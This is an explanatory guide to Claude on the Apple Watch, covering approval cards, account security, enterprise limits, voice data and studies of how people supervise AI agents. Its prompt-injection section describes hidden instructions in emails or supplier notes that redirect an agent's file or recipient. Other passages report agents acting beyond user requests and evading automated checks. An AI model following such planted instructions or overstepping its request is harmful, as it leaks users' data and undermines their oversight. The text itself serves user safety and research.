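Notifying the channel also changes something outside the chat. "Allow once" covers only this announcement. "Always allow" would let Claude send later messages without a card, and Anthropic doesn't say that the permission would apply only to the launch channel. The user could also approve the increase but decline the message, for example to wait an hour for crash reports before telling the team.

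All this assumes a chat in Manual, with no lasting permissions. In Auto, Claude might complete all three steps without showing a card, because the user asked for each one and the automated check may find nothing wrong. A team that wants a person to confirm every increase should choose "Always ask" for the function that changes the rollout, and make sure nobody later taps "Always allow" for it.

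## What protects the account if the watch is lost, shared or managed by an employer?

Claude can't tell who taps an approval card. Anthropic doesn't describe a passcode or any other identity check inside the watch app, so anyone who gets hold of the watch while it is unlocked can probably approve actions as its owner. The account's main protections are the watch's lock and the owner's ability to sign the watch out of Claude from another device.

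### Signing in through the iPhone

Once the iPhone has signed the watch in, Anthropic sends an email to say that the account has a new Apple Watch.

If the user didn't expect the email, someone else may have added a watch to their account, but Anthropic also sends it after the user reinstalls Claude and occasionally when the iPhone renews its security key. The email gives the location as "Unknown location" even when nothing is wrong, so the location doesn't help the user tell these cases apart.

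The list of active sessions on the Claude website can help people notice if someone else is using their account. Each session is a login on one device or browser, and Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* explains that the list includes the device and the time of the latest activity. If someone's watch has been in a drawer all week but the list shows a watch using Claude this morning, they have good reason to worry.

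In that case, Anthropic advises logging out of all devices, under "Settings" and then "Account" on the website. Users can't do this from the phone apps, but it takes effect immediately in browsers, phone apps and desktop apps, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* They can then log back in through Google or with a link that Anthropic emails them. An intruder who controls the user's email could do the same, so it makes sense to change the email password too.

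If the watch shows "Looking for iPhone…", the user should bring the watch and phone together and open Claude on the phone. Because of the 14-day sign-in rule, someone who leaves their phone at home for a three-week trip will probably lose Claude on the watch partway through.

A login on the web version lasts 28 days and renews as the person uses the site, so a browser in daily use may never need another one. Under the stricter rule for the watch, a lost watch should lose access to Claude within about two weeks even if its owner does nothing, though that is still long enough for someone to read private chats.

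### Signing out, lending and sharing

If the user ends the session on the watch, the watch signs in again the next time it is near the iPhone. If they then lend the watch to a relative in the same house, Claude could be signed in again a few minutes later.

Anthropic gives two ways to sign out properly:

- **Sign out of Claude on the iPhone.** This also signs out the watch.
- **Remove Claude in the Watch app on the iPhone.** This stops Claude on the watch only, so the user can keep using it on the phone.

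Removing the app is usually the better choice before lending the watch. Before selling it, the owner should unpair it from the iPhone. Apple's *System security for watchOS* explains that unpairing makes the iPhone send the watch a command to delete all its content.

Sharing a watch permanently is harder because an Apple Watch can be paired with only one iPhone at a time. A couple who take turns wearing one would both use the Claude account on that phone. Each could open the other's recent chats, and transcripts of both people's conversations would go into the same history.

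### If the watch is lost

Anthropic tells users to end the watch's session first and then mark the watch as lost:

1. On claude.ai, open "Settings" and then "Account".
2. Find Apple Watch under "Active sessions" or "Where you're logged in".
3. Open the menu next to it, select "Terminate" and confirm.
4. Mark the watch as lost in Find My, Apple's service for locating missing devices.

The first three steps cut the watch off from Claude, and the fourth protects everything else on it. Anthropic doesn't explain the order, but it makes sense because the owner can end the session from any browser, presumably even if the watch is offline. Find My depends more on the watch having a connection. Apple says the owner's contact details appear on an offline watch only once it reconnects, and the remote lock probably has to wait too.

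Marking the watch as lost puts it in Lost Mode, which Apple says locks it with a passcode and suspends its payment cards. The owner can add a phone number and a message for whoever finds it. An owner who never set a passcode can still use Lost Mode but has to create one when turning it on, according to Apple's *Use Lost Mode in Find Devices on iCloud.com*.

Find My only works if the owner enabled it before losing the watch, but setting it up on the iPhone also sets it up on the watch. The owner can then use it to erase the watch remotely. Find My can't locate the watch after it is erased, so it is better to look for it first. The owner can end the Claude session even without Find My.

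Selecting "Terminate" ends the watch's session, but the watch may not stay signed out if it is still near the iPhone. A device normally has to log in again, but the iPhone does this for the watch. This hardly matters if the watch is lost at home, but it matters much more if a thief has taken both devices.

If both the watch and the phone are missing, the owner should log out of all devices, including the phone, and then put both in Lost Mode. They can do this in a browser on a borrowed computer. Apple doesn't require a two-factor authentication code to open the device finder on its iCloud website, so the owner can use it without the phone that would normally receive the code.

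### What the passcode and Wrist Detection add

Anthropic recommends setting a passcode on the watch and keeping Wrist Detection on. Wrist Detection uses a sensor to tell whether someone is wearing the watch. Apple explains that a watch with a passcode locks when the wearer takes it off. If it falls off during a run, it should be locked by the time a stranger picks it up. Apple's security guide says the watch locks "soon after" removal, so a thief who pulls it off someone's wrist might have a brief chance to use it.

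Anyone who picks up a watch without a passcode can use it. If the watch has a passcode but Wrist Detection is off, it stays unlocked when its owner takes it off, unless they lock it manually. Apple turns Wrist Detection on by default, and turning it off requires the passcode.

Some people turn off Wrist Detection because the watch keeps locking while they are wearing it. A loose strap or a tattoo that blocks the sensor's light can cause this. Apple suggests first adjusting the fit or trying the other wrist. With Wrist Detection off, Apple Pay asks for the passcode before each payment, but Anthropic doesn't describe anything similar for Claude. Someone who finds the watch might be able to send a message from the owner's Slack account without knowing the passcode.

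Another setting, "Unlock with iPhone", unlocks the watch when the owner unlocks their phone within about 10 metres of it. If a flatmate puts on the watch in the next room, the owner could unlock it for them just by checking their own phone.

### What someone with an unlocked watch could reach

Until the owner ends the session, a person with the unlocked watch could probably:

- open recent chats and ask Claude what they contain
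- ask Claude to search connected services, such as for a bank statement in the owner's email
- send messages or make other changes through those services, and approve the cards themselves
- ask about the owner's calendar and reminders, unless the owner has chosen "Never" for them.

The owner's earlier choices determine which of these actions bring up an approval card. Even when one appears, it offers little protection here, because the person reading it is the one making the request.

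They would also need an internet connection. A watch with cellular service already has one. Other watches automatically join Wi-Fi networks that the owner's iPhone has used, and a person with the unlocked watch can connect it to their own network in the settings.

Someone with the unlocked watch may do the most harm by tapping "Always allow", which would also affect the owner's other devices. Anthropic doesn't say that ending the watch's session removes the permission. After losing an unlocked watch, the owner should therefore check the permissions for each connected service on the Claude website, and any messages sent while the watch was missing.

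### When an employer manages the account

An organisation that manages its employees' devices can make the watch itself safer by requiring Wrist Detection. Apple also notes that employees may be unable to turn off the passcode when an organisation manages the paired iPhone.

On Enterprise plans, the watch app is off by default, and the employer also decides whether employees get it. Anthropic doesn't offer the app in Claude for Intune or to organisations in any of the other situations below.

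| Situation | What it means |
|---|---|
| Claude for Intune | Apparently a version of Claude for organisations that use Microsoft Intune to manage work apps and devices |
| HIPAA enabled | The organisation has set up Claude to handle patient data under HIPAA, a US health privacy law |
| Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) | The organisation encrypts its Claude data with a key that it controls |
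| Set up for FERPA | The organisation has protections for student records under FERPA, a US education privacy law |
| Chat turned off | Members can't have ordinary conversations with Claude |
| Claude Mobile blocked | Members can't use Claude's phone apps |

Anthropic gives no reasons for these exclusions. The last one, at least, would be hard to avoid because the watch signs in through the iPhone app.

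Microsoft says Intune lets an organisation protect the data in a work account without affecting personal data in the same app. PromptArmor's *Configure Claude for your organization*, an interactive guide to Claude's administrator settings, describes the Chat setting as a single switch for the whole organisation. An organisation that turned Chat off could presumably turn it back on if its members wanted to use the watch.

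Organisations can't easily reverse the HIPAA and encryption choices. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* is for hospitals, insurers and other organisations that handle protected health information. Only the account's Primary Owner can turn on HIPAA, and they can't turn it off again in the organisation's settings. A hospital whose doctors want Claude on their watches will therefore probably have to wait for Anthropic to change its rules.

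A doctor with a personal Pro plan can install the watch app, but shouldn't use it to talk about identifiable patients. Anthropic says organisations need the HIPAA-ready version of Claude to process protected health information, and that version isn't available on individual plans.

With customer-managed keys, the organisation keeps its key in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt data such as chats, projects and files (Anthropic, *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*). If the organisation disables the key, Anthropic loses access to that data within about an hour. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns that an organisation can't remove or replace a key after attaching it.

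The FERPA exclusion probably affects American school districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's free offering for school staff. *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* promises these districts the full Enterprise product, including the mobile apps, but doesn't mention the watch. Anthropic's *K-12 terms* keep student data under the school's control.

The watch exclusion may not apply to teachers who signed up individually. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* promises them "FERPA-aligned protections", but the exclusion refers only to organisations. To find out, they can check whether the app works on their watch.

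Enterprise owners can also ask Anthropic's support team to disable voice mode. Anthropic doesn't say how this affects the watch app, but little of the app would be usable without voice.

Even where an employer permits the app, Claude can't use the watch's location on Team and Enterprise plans.

Employers may also be able to read what their employees say to Claude. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a tool that gives organisations access to members' chat histories, which include transcripts of spoken conversations. A personal account is a better choice for discussing private matters, such as a job offer from a competitor.

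### What happens to voice recordings

Anthropic hasn't clearly said what it does with the audio from conversations on the watch. Its most specific promises are about dictation, a separate feature that turns speech into a written prompt.

Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* says that on the Free, Pro and Max plans, the company deletes the recording after converting it to text. It doesn't train its models on users' voices, but it may train them on the text if users have allowed it to train on their chats. Anthropic's article of the same name for commercial products also says that the company deletes recordings and doesn't train on voices.

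The watch uses voice mode rather than dictation, and neither article mentions voice mode. Anthropic's help pages for voice mode and the watch don't cover recordings either. In May 2026, when voice mode was about a year old, Anthropic's *Data Handling & Retention* listed seven privacy articles, including the one on dictation but none on voice mode.

Anthropic most likely treats voice mode recordings the same way. Both features turn speech into text, and "We do not use your voice for training our models" is a broad statement, even though it appears in an article about dictation. But this is an inference, and a lawyer discussing a confidential case on the watch shouldn't rely on it.

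Several questions about the watch remain open:

- How long does a recording exist before Anthropic deletes it?
- Does the watch or the iPhone keep a copy?
- Does another company process the audio?
- What happens to the voices of people nearby, given that hands-free mode listens continuously?

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when someone on a consumer plan deletes a chat, its text disappears from their history immediately and from Anthropic's storage systems within 30 days. If they allow training, Anthropic may keep chat data for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify them. Enterprise customers can set their own retention periods.

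The five-year period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes. So someone who allows training and then continues a months-old chat from their watch may make that chat available for training too. They can later keep a particular chat out of future training by deleting it, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*.

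## Are approvals on a watch or by voice informed decisions?

These approvals can be informed decisions, but the app leaves that up to the user. Users can tap "Show details" to read a request before answering it, or tap "Allow once" straight away. Anthropic doesn't say that they have to open the details first. When Claude asks aloud, they can answer without looking at the watch.

To make an informed decision, the user has to know what Claude is about to do and have a real chance to refuse. Four experiments published in 2026 tested how well people supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, as Claude does. None of the experiments tested approvals on a watch or by a spoken "yes".

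### Why ask on the wrist?

Suppose a user out on a walk asks Claude to email a client to confirm Thursday's meeting. If Claude couldn't ask for permission on the watch, the user would have to either wait until they reached their phone or let Claude send emails without asking. With the card, they can allow this one email and decide about the next one later. They can also refuse before the email is sent, which matters because it is hard to take back.

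The best evidence for asking about each action comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

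One group approved or denied every action. Another group set a standing rule beforehand of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The first group blocked 59.6% of the extra actions, and the second blocked about 40%.

This doesn't show that advance permission caused most of the damage. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still asked them about most of the extra actions. They approved 67% of those requests, whereas the people who decided on everything approved 40%. Only 15 extra actions went ahead under an "allow" rule. It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt already protected by the rules, or the two groups may have differed from the start, because Yan added some later participants only to the group with rules.

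Approving an extra action wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who decided case by case, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked about two-thirds of the other extra actions.

Yan's experiment is the closest of the four to Claude for Apple Watch because it used ordinary consumers, everyday tasks and plain-language requests. Participants who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision, which is realistic for a watch. But they had nothing to do except supervise the assistant for about 11 minutes, and a person answering a card during a run will probably be less careful.

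### Small screens and spoken questions

A watch can show only a few lines at once, and "Show details" only partly solves this. Anthropic doesn't say whether the details include the full text of a long email or the contents of an attachment. The watch is probably good enough for approving a one-line Slack message. For an email with a contract attached, the user can decline and continue the chat on their phone, where they have more room to check it.

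Users may also be walking or driving when a card appears. A spoken answer keeps their hands free, but they still have to think about the request. Anthropic doesn't describe a setting that holds requests until the user has stopped moving, or say how long a card waits for an answer. A driver who isn't sure can say "no" and, after parking, ask Claude to try again.

A spoken question can also leave out something important. If Claude asks, "Shall I send the file to Tom?", the user doesn't hear which file or which Tom it means. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude has to include when it asks aloud. Before answering, the user can look at the card, which also appears, or ask Claude to read out the recipient and the message.

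But then they are relying on Claude's account of what it is about to do. Anthropic avoids this in its automated check for Claude Code, the company's programming product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the check receives the user's messages and the actions Claude is trying to take, but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. Someone who says "yes" to a spoken question has heard only Claude's explanation. For anything important, reading the details on the card is therefore better, if they show the actual request and not just Claude's summary.

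Users also can't correct a request on the card. Some systems for building agents let the user approve, reject or edit an action, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval. On the watch, users have to decline and wait for a new card, a small nuisance that could tempt them to approve a message that is nearly right.

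### Prompt injection

An attacker can attempt prompt injection by hiding instructions in something Claude reads, such as an email, without needing the user's password or watch.

The details of a request therefore matter even when the user was expecting it. Someone who has asked Claude to answer a supplier's email will expect a card about sending an email. If hidden instructions have changed the recipient or the attachment, the card may look right until the user opens the details.

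Sometimes even the details of a request aren't enough for an informed decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into the file. The agent then asks to send the ordinary-looking file to the right auditor. The user could read every word of that request and still not know that the file contains the data they wanted to keep private.

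Claude has become hard to attack in this way, at least in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested the July 2026 version for Anthropic, running each of 72 attack scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Auto on. Even without Auto or any approvals, the average success rate was 0.09%. However, Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tailored to the current models might succeed more often. The results with Auto also don't cover Haiku, the model that free users get on the watch.

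A harmful request can also come from an honest mistake. Anthropic describes a case where a user told Claude to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system, and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name. On a watch, a similar mistake might be sending a message to the wrong Alex. Most users probably face this kind of mistake more often than an attack, and reading the recipient's name is often enough to catch it.

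### How much detail people need

Hossain and colleagues also tested how the information in a request affects people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, and each group saw a different version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
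|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the first two rows is the closest match to the effect of tapping "Show details" on the watch. People who saw the exact details approved fewer harmful requests, but still more than four in ten. They also took about seven seconds longer, which is a long time for someone crossing a street.

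The fourth version included a short statement of what the action would do. In the auditor example, the volunteers read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Two sentences like that would fit on a watch, so the small screen doesn't rule out a more informative card. Producing a reliable statement is harder, because the system has to track where the file's contents came from. Anthropic doesn't describe anything like this for the watch.

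The advantage of the fourth version over the third is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the effect could range from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The evidence that more information helps is stronger, since the rate of harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% between the first and third versions.

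The exact percentages probably don't apply to the watch. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, while a Claude user might go months without seeing a harmful one and so have less reason to be suspicious. But many of the harmful requests were like the auditor example, where the problem lay in an earlier step, and a message to the wrong person should be easier to notice.

### Divided attention

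People can miss a problem simply because they are busy with their task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with AI agents on tasks such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. The researchers manipulated the agents to mislead participants, for example by ranking the wrong candidate first.

Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. The figure rose to 20.0% with a small reminder next to every answer, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious. Participants often explained that they had been concentrating on finishing the task.

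This gives some support to the card, which also interrupts the user and requires an answer. But Li and colleagues showed their alert only when something was wrong, while the card also appears for routine requests, so it is a weaker warning. Even with the alert, three-quarters of participants noticed nothing.

Li and colleagues required participants to use a desktop or laptop, and they measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they refused an action. The study therefore can't show how many bad requests people would approve on a watch, but it does show that people can overlook serious problems on a full-sized screen. They are unlikely to be more alert while walking through traffic or talking to a friend.

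### Approval fatigue

People who see many requests tend to examine each one less carefully, which researchers call approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%.

Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they do object when Claude shows them something they want to read. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

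Anthropic tested carelessness more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures may not apply directly to the watch. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A computer command is also harder to understand than "Send this message to Maria". And Anthropic published the results when it made Auto the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

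The decline over a session is more relevant, because it fits older research. In a field experiment cited by Hossain and colleagues, people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

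Watch users will probably see requests less often than programmers do. Someone who approves three messages a day would take more than two weeks to reach 50 requests, and would have time to recover between them. A habit could still form over several months, especially if the person also approves requests on their phone and computer.

Approval fatigue can also lead people to turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request hadn't made clear what would happen. The paper concluded that too many uninformative requests drive people to always allow actions. Watch users may be especially tempted to choose "Always allow" when they don't feel like thinking about it.

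Repeated approvals are therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, makes the same point and recommends that tools account for it. A user who has tapped "Allow once" for 30 emails may be happy for Claude to send any email, or may just have wanted to clear the prompts.

### How often the automated check misses something

Auto is Anthropic's main answer to approval fatigue. Whether it makes people safer depends on what its automated check misses and how carefully those people would otherwise have read the requests.

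In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed, so combining their decisions with the check would have raised the total only to 943.

In earlier tests, which Anthropic published in March, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a general instruction to tidy something up as permission to delete it permanently.

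Anthropic has since improved the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo created attacks to find the check's weaknesses, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of how much the check misses in normal use.

The company also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the Auto sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

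All of these figures come from Claude Code. In Yan's experiment, a third group of participants used an automated review of everyday actions. The review correctly flagged all seven extra actions and left the decision to the participants, who approved 46% of them. So even if a check finds every questionable action, the result can still depend on how carefully a person reads the card.

Anthropic wrote in March that Auto is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It is more clearly an improvement for those who would otherwise approve everything. Watch users who realise they no longer read the cards may be safer using Auto for routine actions and keeping "Always ask" for the few that could do serious harm.

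### What happened with login requests

Companies have dealt with a similar problem in login security. Many accounts require a second step after the password, such as tapping "Approve" on a phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can send repeated requests until the owner approves one by mistake or to make them stop.

Weinert (2022) reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of Microsoft users accepted a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords could expect to get into about ten accounts by sending one request to each.

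Microsoft's remedy was number matching. The login screen shows a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into Microsoft Authenticator, the company's phone app for approving logins. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request with a careless tap. Microsoft also began showing which app the user was logging in to and roughly where the login came from. Weinert wrote that these two changes eliminated the attacks in studies with customers, but didn't say how many people took part.

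Microsoft (2018) announced a public preview of its Authenticator app for Apple Watch in August 2018. Authenticator has had no watch app since its January 2023 release because, according to Microsoft's current support page, the watch app was "incompatible with Authenticator security features". Microsoft turned on number matching for all Authenticator notifications on 8 May 2023, according to SC Media's *Microsoft enables number matching for all Authenticator push notifications*.

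Microsoft doesn't name those features. Number matching is the most likely one, because the same page says it doesn't work with Apple Watch notifications. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Authenticator Support for Apple Watch Ends in January* (2022) also noted that Microsoft had added number matching and extra information about logins in October, shortly before it announced the end of the watch app.

Okta, another login security company, removed its own watch app in June 2023. An Okta employee told a customer on the company's support forum that the app was incompatible with security features and that very few people used it. Okta users could still answer "yes" or "no" to a notification on the watch, but they needed another device for number challenges.

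These decisions don't mean that Claude's approval card is unsafe. A fraudulent login request arrives when the owner isn't trying to log in, while Claude's card normally appears during a conversation the user started. Typing a number would confirm that the user is in the conversation, but not that they have read the message Claude wants to send. Microsoft accepts a "yes" or "no" when someone logs in to one of its apps on the same phone as Authenticator, because the request appears only on the device where the login began.

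The extra information about logins is the more useful precedent. Microsoft shows the app and location in the notification, so the user doesn't have to look for them. Anthropic could put the recipient and the name of any attachment on the first screen of the card. For riskier actions, it could also ask the user to confirm the most important fact, for example by choosing between two contacts called Tom. Anthropic's instructions don't describe a step like this.

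### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much careful reading could matter. Suppose Claude makes 200 requests over several months and two of them (1%) are harmful.

| How the user handles the requests | Harmful requests caught | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reads them carefully | 80% | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Glances at them | 40% | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Doesn't see them because Claude never asks | 0% | 2 |

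A careful reader who approves an average of 0.4 harmful requests still has a 36% chance of approving at least one, assuming they catch or miss each request independently. For someone who only glances at the requests, the chance is 84%.

Approval fatigue would change the result. If someone reads the first 50 requests carefully and then glances at the other 150, an average of 1.0 harmful requests get through, assuming the harmful ones are equally likely at any point. This is much closer to the result for someone who glances at everything.

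The example leaves out automated checks. If Claude never asked but a check caught 89% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's coding experiment, an average of about 0.2 harmful actions would get through. That is about half the careful reader's figure, but the 80% behind that figure is made up, so this doesn't show that the check is better than a careful person.

It also leaves out the burden on the user. Answering 200 requests would take about 27 minutes at eight seconds each, as in Yan's experiment, and 78 minutes at the 23 seconds people took with the exact details in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A more suspicious user would also refuse some harmless requests and have to repeat them.

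Most importantly, the calculation treats every harmful action as equally bad. You might have to apologize for telling the wrong colleague that you are running late, but you could lose your job for sending them a confidential salary list. Someone who glances at most cards but always opens the details before sending a file could therefore come to less harm than someone who catches more mistakes overall but misses a serious one.

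## How does it compare with other assistants on watches?

Claude works on the Apple Watch even when the iPhone isn't nearby, which is its clearest difference from the other assistants there. The new version of Siri needs the phone nearby, and Muse, Meta's AI agent, probably does too. But Siri is much better at controlling the watch, and Muse lets people type. Google's Gemini runs on Android watches, so hardly anyone will have to choose between it and Claude on the same watch.

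| | Claude | Siri in watchOS 27 | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to start | Open the app or tap the complication | Raise the wrist and speak, or open the Siri app | Open the app or tap the complication, then type, dictate or call |
| Use without the iPhone nearby | Yes, on Wi-Fi or cellular | Probably not for the new AI features | Probably not |
| Earlier chats | Continues recent ones | Continues them | Unclear, but users should be able to check on running tasks |
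| What it can change | Connected services such as Slack, but not the watch's own calendar or reminders | Messages, reminders, workouts, settings and smart home devices | Email, meetings, bookings and grocery orders, through linked accounts |
| How it asks permission | A card, and sometimes a spoken question | Not described in Apple's overview | Users should be able to approve tasks on the watch |

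### What Siri gains from being built in

Siri can start a workout when the wearer raises their wrist and says "Start a 30-minute outdoor run", an example from Apple's guide to Siri on the Apple Watch Ultra. To use Claude, the wearer has to open the app or tap its complication first, and Anthropic doesn't describe any way for Claude to start a workout. Siri can also open apps, adjust settings, find the wearer's other Apple devices and control smart home accessories, according to Apple's user guide for watchOS 27.

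Raising the wrist to talk to Siri may not work for everyone, though. MacRumors' *Hands-On With watchOS 27* (2026) reported in June that the new system turns off little-used features, including Raise to Speak, to save battery. Apple's description mentions only that the watch may suggest battery optimisations. If Siri stops responding to a raised wrist after the update, this setting is the first thing to check.

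Siri AI, the new version of Siri in watchOS 27, can also search more of a person's information than Claude can. Apple's examples include a driving licence number, the door code for a holiday rental and the details in a saved note. Claude could still find the door code if the host had emailed it and the user had connected Gmail.

The two assistants also handle different tasks. According to an older edition of Apple's guide, Siri can set a reminder or add an ingredient to a grocery list. Claude can't do either from the watch. Apple says Siri AI can also act within apps, for example by sharing flight details with family or setting a new goal for the Activity rings, which track daily movement. These are small personal tasks, while Claude is more useful for work in outside services, such as posting an update in a team's Slack channel.

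Apple's overview of watchOS 27 doesn't say when Siri asks before acting, so it isn't clear whether Siri users get anything like Claude's approval card.

### Where Siri needs more than Claude does

Siri is part of the watch's operating system, but its new version, Siri AI, seems to depend on the phone more than Claude does. *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (MacRumors, July 2026) reported that Siri AI relies on a nearby iPhone for processing, and that the phone must support Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apple may have changed this since the beta. If it hasn't, a runner with a cellular watch who leaves their phone at home can still rehearse a presentation with Claude but can't use Siri AI. Simpler Siri requests, such as starting the run, may still work.

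Siri AI also needs a newer watch. watchOS 27 runs on the Series 9 and later, the Ultra 2 and later, and the SE 3. People with a Series 6, 7 or 8, a second-generation SE or the first Ultra can use Claude but not Siri AI. The iPhone has to be recent enough as well, according to eWeek's July article *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta*. The article concluded that limits on hardware, regions and reliability made it too early for most businesses to adopt Siri AI on the watch.

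Siri can now continue a conversation across devices, as Claude already could. A new Siri app keeps chats in one place, so a user can ask something on the iPhone and carry on from the watch. But Siri and Claude presumably can't see each other's chats.

### Muse

Meta added Apple Watch support to Muse on 9 November 2026. MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026) describes an app that lets users text the Muse character, dictate to it or call it. Typing helps where speaking aloud is awkward.

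Muse is more like Claude than Siri is, because it works through accounts the user has linked. It can handle email, coordinate meetings, deal with bills, book reservations and order groceries, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026).

Mehta (2026) gives the best account of approvals in *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta’s Muse AI agent*, writing that users should be able to approve tasks from the watch and check on ones already running. Mehta describes the watch as a remote control for an agent that needs the phone, which suggests Muse is of little use when the phone is at home. Mehta relied partly on a picture Meta had posted and was writing about the Wear OS version, so the Apple Watch version may differ. Mehta doesn't say what an approval request shows or whether users can give lasting permission.

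Muse can make payments for the user. On 11 November, Mehta reported that Meta hadn't clarified whether people could pay directly from the watch or would have to confirm on their phones. If a tap on the watch is enough, approving the wrong request could immediately cost someone money.

AppleInsider's *Muse AI now available on Apple Watch, but don't bother with it* (2026) argues that Muse's risks and privacy implications outweigh any benefits. Android Authority, where Mehta writes, tried Muse in October and found it useful even on the free plan, but that was before the watch app existed. The concern about risk partly applies to Claude, which can also read and change things in people's accounts.

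### Gemini and Android watches

Keverenge notes that people can talk to Gemini on Pixel and Galaxy watches without taking out their phones, but doesn't cover what Gemini can change from the watch or how it asks permission. Those two points matter most for a comparison with Claude's approval card.

For most people, the phone they own will determine the choice, because an Apple Watch needs an iPhone and current Wear OS watches need an Android phone. Anthropic hadn't announced a Wear OS app as of 2 December 2026, and on 4 December its instructions for using Claude on a watch still covered only the Apple Watch.

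Muse is available on both kinds of watch, so someone who moves from an iPhone to an Android phone could keep using it on their wrist with a new watch. They would lose Claude on the watch, but their chats would still be in the Claude app on the phone.

### Was Claude first?

Claude was first only in a narrow sense. iMagazine's *Claude trafił na Apple Watch* (2026) calls Anthropic the first of the "big three" chatbot makers to reach the Apple Watch. The article doesn't name the three, but they are presumably OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also notes that Muse arrived about three weeks earlier. Gemini was already on Wear OS watches.

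Claude seems to be ahead of ChatGPT on the Apple Watch. Faisal wrote on 3 December that ChatGPT still had no native Apple Watch app, meaning one built for the watch itself. Erard (2026), in *Claude se adelanta a ChatGPT y ya tiene app*, finds this surprising because OpenAI had made a deal with Apple to build its AI into Apple's operating systems. Erard adds that relations between the companies have since cooled noticeably and that they have had legal disputes.

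People searching for ChatGPT on their watch may find other apps instead. One is *Ask AI*, a third-party app that offers a "ChatGPT-powered assistant" for $5. Its App Store listing says it has no data from 2024 or later, so it would be a poor choice for questions about recent events.

### Unofficial Claude apps

Claude was available on watches months before Anthropic released its own app. According to iMagazine, people had relied on third-party apps and homemade shortcuts. Users typically have to give these apps an API key, a private code that lets the app send requests to Claude, and pay for what they use.

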